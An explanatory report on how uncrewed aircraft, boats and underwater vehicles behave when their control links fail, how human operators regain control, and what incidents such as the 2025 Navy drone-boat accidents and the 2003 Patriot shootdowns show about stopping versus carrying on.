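A fading link can easily produce this situation, because a last command may get through after several heartbeats have gone missing. Designers can guard against it by letting the fallback action continue until a steady series of heartbeats shows that the link is back. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but a fault that depends on a command arriving at exactly the wrong moment can stay hidden for a long time.

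The operators restored the link by moving to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field, part of the same naval air station. The helicopter could evidently still receive commands, and at 37 kilometres it was well within the radio horizon for its height. A second station would not have helped if the helicopter's own receiver had failed.

The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, developed a software correction and imposed operating restrictions. It planned to resume flights on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010).

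### How flight termination works

If a drone can neither regain its link nor reach a place to land, the last resort is flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight to protect people below. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* calls for agreements with air traffic control facilities to include termination points for a lost link and a plan for a flyaway, in which a drone leaves its intended path and operators cannot bring it back.

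In a command system, a safety officer sends a coded signal to a receiver on the aircraft. Like a ground vehicle's emergency stop, the receiver should not depend on the main power supply or the steering software, and it should use a different radio frequency from the normal link. Depending on the aircraft, the signal may cut off the fuel, force the control surfaces to cause a dive, or open a parachute. On some missiles, it sets off an explosive charge.

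A fixed-wing aircraft may glide a long way after its fuel is cut off. One that moves 15 metres forward for every metre it descends could travel 57 kilometres from a height of 12,500 feet. Forcing the aircraft into a dive keeps the crash closer to the chosen point, while a parachute softens the impact but lets the wind carry the aircraft.

Onboard logic can end the flight without a command if the termination receiver has lost its own signal for too long, or if the aircraft is about to cross a boundary that staff set before the flight. It has to act before the boundary because the aircraft keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance, an aircraft that starts to dive from 2,000 feet while flying forward at 50 metres per second would take about 11 seconds to reach the ground and travel another 560 metres. If the system needs a second to react, it has to begin at least 610 metres before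 the boundary.

Onboard logic still works when jamming blocks every command, but a false position could make it destroy a healthy aircraft or fail to act on a stray one. A command system leaves the judgement to a person, but it needs a signal to get through, and the person can make a mistake. Christian Fighter Pilot, a military aviation blog, relays press accounts of a Pentagon test report in which an operator's headset wire pressed a spacebar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct mechanism. This is weak evidence, because the blog itself doubts that a single button could trigger self-destruction. The Department of Defense's rule of two separate actions should prevent this kind of accident. The system also has to meet strict reliability requirements, because an unintended termination destroys the aircraft.

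If a drone has no working termination system, the only option left may be to shoot it down. The Register describes an MQ-9 over Afghanistan that failed to follow its lost-link procedure and did not respond to its operators. A crewed US fighter shot it down before it could cross into a neighbouring country.

### Boats: idle, hold position, circle or return

A boat's simplest fallback is to idle its engine. This requires no navigation and greatly reduces the force of any collision, but the boat drifts. In a current of 2 knots, a boat half a nautical mile from a shipping lane reaches it in 15 minutes.

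Holding position prevents the drift, provided that the boat has fuel, working propulsion and an accurate position. Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports a claim by the manufacturer MARTAC that its T38 drone boat held its assigned station while running on one engine for two days. The crew chose to use one engine to extend the boat's time at sea, so this tested endurance rather than the response to a lost link. It suggests that a boat with two engines could hold position after losing one, at least in moderate waves.

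Some boats steer poorly at low speed because their rudders need water flowing past them. Circling may be easier for these boats than holding still, although it takes more room and other vessels have to keep clear of the whole circle. Both responses eventually use up the fuel, and the boat then drifts.

Returning to a base or meeting point requires fuel, a safe route and a way to avoid other vessels, which may have moved since the operators planned the route. Some boats are also too slow to return against a current. *Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) describes the Lightfish, a solar-powered boat that crossed 4,000 miles of the Atlantic in just over two months. It averaged about 2 knots, so an opposing current of the same speed could hold it in place.

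During that crossing, Navy fleets handed control of the Lightfish to one another at least twice a day. After each handover, the new controllers need to know which fallback instructions are on board, as the 2017 MQ-9 crash showed. Several boats may also lose their links at once. A Starlink outage caused this during a Navy exercise in August 2025, according to Hoodline's *Starlink Snafu Leaves Navy Drones Dead in the Water Off California Coast* (2026). If all the boats start returning at the same time, their routes need to be far enough apart to prevent collisions.

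### Underwater vehicles: surface, settle or shut down

Most radio signals penetrate only a short distance into seawater, so a submerged vehicle is normally out of radio contact. Sound reaches further but carries little data and travels at only about 1,500 metres per second. A stop command from 9 kilometres away takes six seconds to arrive, and the confirmation takes another six. An underwater vehicle can rely on limits that it checks itself, such as a maximum depth, a minimum battery charge or a deadline for finishing the mission, instead of reacting to every loss of contact.

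Surfacing lets an underwater vehicle find its position by satellite and call for recovery. Engineers can make the vehicle slightly buoyant, so that it rises when its motor stops, or fit it with a weight held by an electromagnet. If the power fails, the weight drops and the vehicle floats up, much as a ground vehicle's spring-applied brake engages when the current stops. But the vehicle may surface under ice or in front of a ship, and near an enemy coast it may reveal its position.

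An underwater vehicle that settles on the bottom stays hidden and away from most traffic. It must be heavy enough to stay there, and its hull must withstand the pressure at that depth. A hull built for 300 metres will not survive at 1,000. The vehicle may also be hard to find. If an unmeasured half-knot current has pushed it off course for four hours, the recovery team will start looking two nautical miles from the right place.

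An underwater vehicle that shuts down in mid-water rises if it is less dense than the water, sinks if it is denser, and drifts at roughly the same depth if the densities match. If the shutdown also turns off its acoustic beacon, searchers may have no signal to follow. Designers therefore have to decide where the vehicle should end up before they decide what to switch off.

### What is public about the newest systems

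Published information on lost-link behaviour is much harder to find for the newest US systems than for the older drones in accident reports. *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (Keenan, 2026) describes sailors using the Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, a small drone boat, in a Baltic exercise, but does not say whether the boat idles, holds position or returns when its link fails. Hagen's account of the Lightfish does not give its lost-link response either.

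A clear public lost-link procedure is also hard to find for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with piloted fighters. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) urged the Air Force to develop "Comm-Out" contingency plans for them. The Air Force now plans to field 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop. Its *Draft Environmental Assessment, Collaborative Combat Aircraft Experimental Operations Unit* (2026) proposes basing up to 52 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where they would make about 1,820 flights a year. The Air Force may have unpublished lost-link procedures for these flights.

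The sequence for older drones may not suit these jets. A jet that climbs or circles after losing its link could cross the path of the fighter beside it, so it may first need to move away in a direction the fighter's pilot already knows. The lost-link sequence also depends on a working autopilot. General Atomics' YFQ-42A, one of the new jets, crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company did not blame a lost link, but a lost-link route that relied on the same calculation would have been no safer.

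Even when a drone broadcasts that it has lost its link, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its fallback action is working. In 2026, a Navy MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone transmitted the lost-link code on its way back from the Persian Gulf, then reportedly switched to the general emergency code. SOFX's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Crashes Over Persian Gulf* reports that the drone descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in about 15 minutes before its signal disappeared. Investigators had not determined the cause, and the tracking data alone could not show whether the descent was programmed or uncontrolled.

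## How does a person take control back, and is there time?

To take control back from a vehicle's software, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the vehicle then has to respond. Researchers call this a takeover. All of this must happen before a collision or other harm, and a delayed picture, a misleading screen or a second vehicle in trouble can easily use up the available time.

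### The steps of a takeover

Suppose an operator is supervising a truck crossing a field at 10 metres per second, and its software fails to detect a ditch. If the camera picture arrives 0.3 seconds late, the truck is 3 metres ahead of where it appears on her screen. She has to recognise the dark line in the picture as a ditch, then choose between braking and steering. Her command then has to cross the radio link before the truck brakes or turns.

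*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on self-driving cars, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request for help and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is the interval between that request and the moment the software disengages. It must be at least as long as the takeover time, and preferably longer, because the driver still needs time after the first input to slow the car.

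These definitions measure time from the car's request for help. The truck in the field would never send one, because its software doesn't detect the ditch. Its operator has to notice the danger herself, and how long that takes depends on where she is looking.

A remote operator also has less information than a driver. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that standard descriptions of automated driving overlook the problems of controlling a vehicle from outside it. The operator knows only what the sensors send back, and can't feel the wheels slip or look over her shoulder. If she has just switched from another vehicle, she may not know which way this one was heading.

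One remedy is to make the vehicle safe before anyone takes over. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes how this could work for civilian vehicles, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle alerts a remote operator while it carries out its fallback action. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state, usually a standstill. She can then drive it or give its software guidance before handing control back. This removes most of the time pressure, but only if the vehicle detects its own problem and can safely stand still.

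### How long people take

Most published takeover times come from people sitting in a car or a driving simulator. Remote operators will probably be slower, since their view of the scene is delayed and incomplete.

In a simulator experiment with 30 participants, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds. Real cars may give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. The paper puts the average reaction time at 2.72 seconds, so a driver who relied on the warning would have reacted about two seconds too late.

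A driver can react quickly without understanding the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares several experiments on how early a car should give its warning. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another study, drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a paper on warnings for drone controllers, describes an experiment in which drivers were watching a video when the car asked them to take over. It made no significant difference whether the request came four or six seconds before the car reached fog, which suggests that the drivers grabbed the wheel without first assessing the road. An explanation given with the request slowed them down. In another experiment, people preferred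 to hear the explanation 30 seconds before the danger and the request 15 seconds before.

The times are much longer for remote operators who have to solve a problem as well as react to it. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising inspection drones through a mixed-reality display, estimated that taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS occupied a pilot for about 38 seconds, including five seconds to understand the situation. Replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds.

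Suppose the picture from the truck in the field is 0.3 seconds late, the operator reacts in 3.12 seconds, the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act. The truck would travel 37 metres before it started to slow down and 47 metres before it stopped. If the operator also needed five seconds to understand the picture, the stopping distance would rise to 97 metres. An automatic stop with the same brakes would need 12 metres from the moment the vehicle detected the ditch.

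An operator can save some of this time by using the emergency stop, because she only has to recognise that something is wrong. To steer round the ditch, she would have to know how long it is and what lies on either side.

### More vehicles for each operator

Armed forces want one person to supervise many vehicles, which leaves less attention for each. Fan-out is a common estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle. It is the average time a vehicle can run without help divided by the average time the operator spends on it when it needs help. In *FleetScape*, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. If every interaction took 38 seconds, the fan-out would be about seven drones, and at 51 seconds, about five. *FleetScape* tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

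Fan-out measures how much work an operator can get through, but not how long a vehicle has to wait for help, which matters more in an emergency. A simple queue model gives a rough estimate of that wait. In this model, each drone runs alone for an average of 263 seconds before it calls for help at random. The operator handles calls in the order they arrive, taking an average of 38 seconds for each. Both times follow exponential distributions.

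Let *Q*(*n*) be the average number of drones that are waiting for the operator or receiving her attention in a fleet of *n*. When a drone calls, it finds on average *Q*(*n* − 1) others ahead of it, so its average wait is

*W*(*n*) = 38 × *Q*(*n* − 1).

It then needs 38 seconds of attention itself. The share of time that each drone spends waiting or receiving help gives

*Q*(*n*) = *n* × (*W*(*n*) + 38) / (*W*(*n*) + 38 + 263).

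Starting from *Q*(0) = 0, the two equations produce these waits:

| Drones per operator | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 51 seconds |
| 10 | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| 15 | 4 minutes 31 seconds |

At the fan-out limit of seven, a drone waits almost a minute before the operator looks at it. She could deal with the most urgent calls first only if she knew which they were. Emergencies also tend to happen together, for instance when jamming affects the whole fleet. A large fleet therefore needs fallback actions that keep each vehicle safe for minutes at a time.

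Experiments and models give different limits on how many machines one person can control because the tasks differ. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight per person, although the paper's own work suggested that this doesn't happen in some tasks. *Should we get involved?* cites a computer model of drone surveillance in which one operator could control up to three drones. The operators in that model were simulated, so the result depends on what the programmers assumed about people.

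Military practice has often required more people than this. U.S. Army Colonel Scott Shaw said that the service sometimes used two soldiers for one robot and was working towards one soldier for many robots, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army's early Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2024) reported that one unit testing early Robotic Combat Vehicles decided it needed three control vehicles for every two robots, rather than the two control vehicles the Army had expected.

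Aircraft can reduce the load on operators by coordinating with each other. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, DARPA described at least one operator per aircraft as the military norm, but its CODE programme let one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. Some trials were run without communications or GPS. If an outage cuts the commander's link to the aircraft, they may keep working together, but the commander cannot override them.

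The newest evidence on ground and air vehicles together comes from an Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026, described by Military Times. In a two-week simulation, 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's Future Vertical Lift programme and a shared set of small drones against an opposing force controlled by people. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

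That is encouraging for small teams, but 13 soldiers shared the work, so the result provides little evidence about one person supervising a large fleet. The study did not test an operational brigade or real vehicles on real ground. Military Times reports no takeover times, and workload ratings can't replace them because a soldier can feel comfortable with the workload and still notice a failing vehicle too late. A separate study by the same laboratory listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as needing more research.

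### Whose command takes priority

A vehicle may receive commands from several people and its own software at once. Imagine that a remote operator orders a truck forward, a second operator orders it left, a mechanic beside it presses the emergency stop, and its software tries to swerve around a rock. If the truck obeyed the latest command, the first operator would cancel the emergency stop by touching the joystick again.

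A safer arrangement ranks commands by type. For a ground vehicle, a stop command from anyone normally overrides any movement command, because an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than an unwanted movement. The stop also stays in force until someone releases it, so a mechanic can rely on it while working under the vehicle.

Only one operator at a time should control steering and speed. If one operator steers left around an obstacle while another steers right, a truck that alternates between their commands may drive straight into it. A second operator should therefore have to request control, and both operators' screens should show when it has been transferred. A commander may need to take control from an operator who has stopped responding, but doing so should require a separate, deliberate command.

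A bystander needs to be able to stop the vehicle but not to steer it, because the vehicle cannot easily check who the bystander is, and the bystander may not know what is on the vehicle's far side. It makes more sense to let someone on board take over the driving, as the Army's 2011 SUV did.

It is harder to decide where the software should rank in this order. An obstacle detector that can veto the operator prevents some collisions, but it may also mistake tall grass for a wall and stop a truck under enemy fire. The operator therefore needs an override, preferably one that requires a deliberate action and expires after a short time. Otherwise she might switch the detector off and forget about it for the rest of the day.

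None of this applies directly to aircraft. When an aircraft is close to the ground, a command to climb may deserve the priority that a ground vehicle gives to braking.

### Mode confusion

A person with authority over a vehicle can still use that authority wrongly because she is mistaken about what the vehicle is doing. Mode confusion means that someone believes a system is in one mode when it is in another. It often arises when the mode changes without a clear signal, or when the same control has different effects in different modes. In the MQ-9 crash at Kanoya, for example, the throttle lever, set to idle, had no effect during the automatic climb but cut engine power once the link returned.

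Handovers between people make mode confusion more likely, because one person may change the mode and another may have to deal with the result. More warnings do not always help, since an operator with ten vehicles may stop noticing small changes on a crowded screen. It is better if the display shows who or what is in control, and if the vehicle also shows this to people nearby who have no screen.

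### The towing accident of June 2025

A US Navy test in California shows how dangerous a hidden change of mode can be. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The blog Isegoria reprinted the passage.

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) out of Channel Islands Harbor Marina. Each GARC ran autonomy software from one of two defence companies, L3Harris or Anduril. The engines were in neutral, and autonomy was off because the safety plan allowed staff to switch it on only when the boats were far enough out to sea.

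A drone with L3Harris software lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, and in this mode it had to stay 80 metres from all other objects. It was still tied to the towboat, so it could not get clear. It sped up and slowed down, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat.

The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. Its movements capsized his boat and threw him into the water. The drone, still attached, then turned and came towards him at speed, and it remains unclear why. Another captain steered his own boat between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out, according to Manson. About three minutes had passed since the drone first moved.

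DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident and confirms the main events. The Navy told DefenseScoop that it happened at about 3:28 p.m. and that emergency responders recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy ended the test early and halted activity for a safety review. It said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* later attributed the command to a human participant.

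Manson gives a more specific cause. Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock meant to keep the drone out of autonomy mode. This explains how the drone could enter that mode, but not what triggered it to do so. The operator's mistake was probably only part of the cause, since Reuters quoted an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the drone's own systems and the external autonomy software.

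After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands of this kind, and made the boats prominently display their current mode. Competing companies also began to share safety lessons. The button makes a mistake on the dock less likely to matter, and the display could warn a towboat captain before he sets off, but neither would let him stop a drone that had already started to move. For that, he would need a stop control on his own boat, or at least a quick way to release the tow line.

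L3Harris told Manson that the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company, and that its software had shown it could control a mix of uncrewed craft and equipment from different manufacturers. Toby Magsig of L3Harris told Reuters that the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the product. Neither statement explains why one mistaken message could disable the lock. Reuters also reported that after another collision between drone boats a few weeks later, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million.

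### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The towboat captain could see the danger but had no control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, had authority over the system but misunderstood the danger.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet also did not reply to the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

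A minute is far longer than the few seconds that drivers need to take the wheel, but the Patriot crew had to judge the software's classification using information mostly from that same software. More time would have helped in this case because the jet's movements would have given the crew new evidence.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts that an officer ordered the launchers into their "ready" state. On this account, the accident involved mode confusion. The order was meant to prepare the launchers to fire, but the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so the order was enough to let the system launch.

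The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This would help only if crews also had the training and independent information to question what the software showed them.

### Taking control from a pilot

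Sometimes the person cannot react in time. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a US fighter that is about to hit the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flew into terrain.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Defence Blog, if the system predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It acts at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

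Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers had earlier tried to solve the problem by putting six different warning systems on the F-16. None of them could help an unconscious pilot, and they often went off so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is almost certain, so it interferes less with normal low flying but leaves no time for a second attempt.

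According to Air Combat Command, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a steep turn. He had less than four seconds to live when the F-16 rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. According to Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system on the F-35 first prompts the pilot to act, takes temporary control if there is no response, and then hands it back.

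The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but their figures come from real flights, so they are stronger evidence than the laboratory's estimate that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that F-16s still carried it in March 2026.

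The task suits automation unusually well because the terrain matches the map and nearly every emergency calls for the same manoeuvre. A truck's software has to deal with ditches, people and other vehicles that aren't on any map, and braking may not be the right response to all of them.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary pull-up may spoil an attack run, but the pilot regains control within seconds. A Patriot crew cannot undo a mistaken launch in the same way, so a person must be able to intervene before the system acts.

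## When does stopping make an accident more likely?

An automatic stop can lead to an accident when the halted vehicle gets in the way of others, or when people have to take risks to recover it. Two US Navy trials off California in 2025 show both problems. In May, a group of drone boats idled during a launch, and crews spent the night towing them in. In July, a drone boat stalled and another ran over it. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy had announced earlier that year that it would expand its tests of small uncrewed boats around Naval Base Ventura County and two nearby harbours between April and August, so it expected to work close to ordinary harbour traffic.

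### The boats that idled in May 2025

In the May trial, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The stationary boats quickly became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel towed them to shore overnight and did not finish until 9 a.m. The trial became public through *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), The Wall Street Journal's investigation of Anduril. A legal blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, carries an excerpt about the trial.

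The trigger was therefore the rejected inputs, and the fallback action was to idle. The reason the boats rejected the inputs is less clear. In a reply relayed by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril blamed a software fault that it says was fixed before testing resumed. The company added that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. Lattice and the boats' own systems may have used different definitions of a valid command, but this is a guess.

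The number of boats that idled is also uncertain. The Navy was trying to launch thirty. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same newspaper report, says that over a dozen idled, while Anduril's reply mentions only "several" that needed a tow.

The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. But in a routine follow-up report that The Wall Street Journal saw, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. Both statements could be true, since the Navy was describing how its staff dealt with the incident and the sailors were describing what might happen next time. But the sailors also complained of continuous safety violations and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, which is harder to reconcile with the Navy's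 statement.

Anduril called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests and said the stories clearly came from competitors, according to The Daily Upside. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that "people get grumpy" when a company disrupts an industry. Neither reply addresses the danger to other vessels. A low failure rate is less reassuring when one fault can stop a dozen boats at once.

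OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a "loss of control of unmanned boats". The operators could no longer direct the boats. Idling was probably sensible for each boat, because a boat that keeps driving forward while rejecting commands could hit anything in its path. But only a tow could end the halt, and many boats needed one at the same time.

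When several boats stop at once, the total time they spend adrift or under tow can grow faster than the number of boats. Suppose 12 boats are idling and three towboats fetch them, each bringing in one boat every 90 minutes. The first three boats reach the shore after an hour and a half, and the last three after six hours. Together, the 12 boats spend 45 hours adrift or under tow, which is 30 times the hour and a half for a single boat.

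Towing is also dangerous. A few weeks later, a drone boat under tow capsized the boat pulling it. Stopping the boats in May was still probably safer than letting a dozen of them move out of control. Launching in small groups may reduce the risk. If the Navy had sent out five boats first, a fault common to all 30 might have appeared while the other 25 were still at the dock.

### The collision in July 2025

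Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled unexpectedly in the July trial and that another hit it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The stalled boat may have stopped itself after detecting a fault, or it may have lost propulsion. Only the first would be an automatic stop, but both would pose the same danger to nearby vessels.

In the video, as The Maritime Executive describes it, a grey boat is adrift when a black one approaches at high speed from its starboard (right) side. The black boat hits a wave, rises out of the water, rides over the grey boat's foredeck and appears to continue on its course. The magazine identified the boats by their appearance, the drifting one as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a BlackSea Technologies GARC. Reuters also matched the black boat's structure and its name, GARC-096, to earlier images.

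Both boats were uncrewed, and neither account mentions injuries. But if a technician had come alongside to restart the Corsair, they could have been in the GARC's path. The accounts do not describe how the boats were recovered.

The cause remains disputed, or at least unexplained. The unnamed person who told Reuters that software failures and human error caused the June towing accident gave the same explanation for this one. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. The Pentagon's pause of its L3Harris contract does not prove that the company's software was responsible.

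The Corsair may have been unable to do anything once it had stalled. The people running the trial already knew that it had stopped and could have halted or diverted the other boats, though they may not have had long. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) gives the GARC's range at 22 knots, at which it would cover 340 metres in 30 seconds. Still, pausing a working boat on a test range does little harm, so the July collision is partly an argument for stopping more boats. If the GARC did keep going after the impact, it also lacked an automatic stop triggered immediately by a collision.

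### A rule for stopping or carrying on

Whether to stop depends on how likely it is that the vehicle is out of control, and on the harm that each choice could cause. Let *q* be the probability that the vehicle is really out of control, *C* the harm if it is and carries on, and *S* the harm that a halt causes at that place. Carrying on causes an average harm of *q* × *C*, while stopping causes *S* whether or not anything was wrong. Stopping is therefore better when

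*q* × *C* > *S*, or *q* > *S* / *C*.

In this example, *C* is 100. On an empty range, where a halt causes a harm of 1, the vehicle should stop if the probability that it is out of control exceeds 1 per cent. In a shipping lane, where a halt causes a harm of 20, the threshold is 20 per cent. The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.

The designer also has to estimate *q*, which depends heavily on false alarms. Take a boat that goes out of control once in 1,000 hours of operation, with a fault detector that catches 95 per cent of these cases but also gives a false alarm every 50 hours. In 1,000 hours, the detector gives an average of 0.95 true alarms and 20 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true is then

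*q* = 0.95 / (0.95 + 20) = 4.5 per cent.

With this detector, the boat should stop on the empty range but carry on in the shipping lane. If engineers reduced the false alarms to one every 500 hours, *q* would rise to 32 per cent, and the boat should stop in both places. Reducing false alarms therefore prevents spurious stops and also makes stopping worthwhile in more situations.

The example keeps *C* at 100 everywhere, which is unrealistic because a runaway boat is more likely to hit something in a shipping lane than on an empty range. If *C* were 400 in the lane, the threshold there would fall from 20 to 5 per cent. If *C* were only 10 on the range, the threshold there would rise from 1 to 10 per cent, and stopping would then require stronger evidence on the range than in the lane.

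Heavy traffic alone is therefore not enough to justify carrying on. The case for carrying on is strongest where standing still is almost as dangerous as moving out of control. For example, if a truck's fault detector goes off while the truck is on a railway crossing, stopping on the rails could be as deadly as anything a faulty truck might do. The truck should normally clear the crossing before stopping, unless it is almost certainly out of control.

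### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to each alarm separately. If a faulty sensor gives an alarm every ten minutes during a two-hour passage through the shipping lane, the boat will stop 12 times. At a harm of 20 per halt, the total is 240, which exceeds the expected harm of 100 from a boat that is certainly out of control. If the operator checks the boat after the first few halts and finds nothing wrong, *q* should fall, and the boat should need stronger evidence before it stops again. But some faults come and go, so it may be wiser to abandon the passage than to keep restarting.

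The harm from stopping also changes over time. A boat that idles in empty water may drift into a shipping lane before anyone reaches it, and a truck that stops safely by day may be hard to see after dark. The estimate of *S* therefore has to include the danger to the recovery crew and cover the whole period until recovery, which lasted overnight in May.

Adding up average harm also hides who bears it. Stopping a supply truck on a public road may protect the soldiers ahead of it while endangering a driver behind it, who never agreed to take part in a military operation. A commander may decide that the risk to this driver should count for more.

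Finally, the rule assumes that the halt works, and it compares stopping only with carrying on unchanged. A vehicle can often reduce the danger in other ways.

### Slowing down first

Suppose that slowing down in the shipping lane reduces the harm done by an out-of-control boat from 100 to 20, and that any slow boat causes a harm of 4 by getting in other vessels' way. The average harm from slowing down is then 20 × *q* + 4.

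| Probability that the boat is out of control | Average harm if it carries on | Average harm if it slows down | Harm if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 | 4.2 | 20 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 14 | 20 |
| 90 per cent | 90 | 22 | 20 |

On these figures, slowing down is the best choice whenever *q* is between 5 and 80 per cent. The original rule would have stopped the boat whenever *q* was over 20 per cent, because it did not include the option of slowing down.

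Slowing from 22 knots to 5 should bring a large benefit, because a boat's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so this removes about 95 per cent of it. Other vessels also get more time to react, since the boat now takes more than two minutes to cover 340 metres.

Gentle braking also helps prevent rear-end collisions on roads. Two trucks are driving in a convoy at 10 metres per second, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react when the front truck brakes. If both trucks brake at 5 metres per second squared, they need a gap of at least 15 metres to avoid a collision. If the front truck brakes at only 2 metres per second squared and the rear truck still brakes at 5, a gap of about 4 metres is enough. However, the front truck then travels 25 metres before it stops instead of 10, so it is more likely to hit anyone in its path. The vehicle should therefore brake hard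 if it detects a person ahead, but it can brake gently if it loses its link on an empty road.

Slowing down works only if the throttle and brakes still respond. Like a ground vehicle's controlled stop, it therefore needs a separate check that cuts the power if the speed isn't falling.

### Leaving the lane or holding position

A vehicle that can still steer may be able to leave the traffic before it stops. A truck could pull onto the verge, and a boat could head for an area that ships do not use. At 5 knots, a boat half a nautical mile from the edge of a shipping lane needs six minutes to get out. It also has to cross the path of other vessels, and it must be able to determine its position and where the lane ends.

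This is a good response to a lost link or a failed camera that the vehicle does not need for steering, but a poor one to a steering or navigation fault. It might not have helped in either California trial. In May, the boats would have had to steer themselves out of the way using software that the sailors thought was dangerously configured. In July, the Corsair had stalled and may have had no propulsion.

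Holding position keeps a boat from drifting into danger. MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) describes a week-long test in January 2026 in which eight Corsairs operated more than 70 nautical miles offshore. During the test, a Corsair held its position for five days, using its engine only when necessary. This is useful evidence of endurance, although it comes from Saronic, which paid for and ran the test. It does not show that a Corsair can hold position after a fault, when its engine or navigation may have failed.

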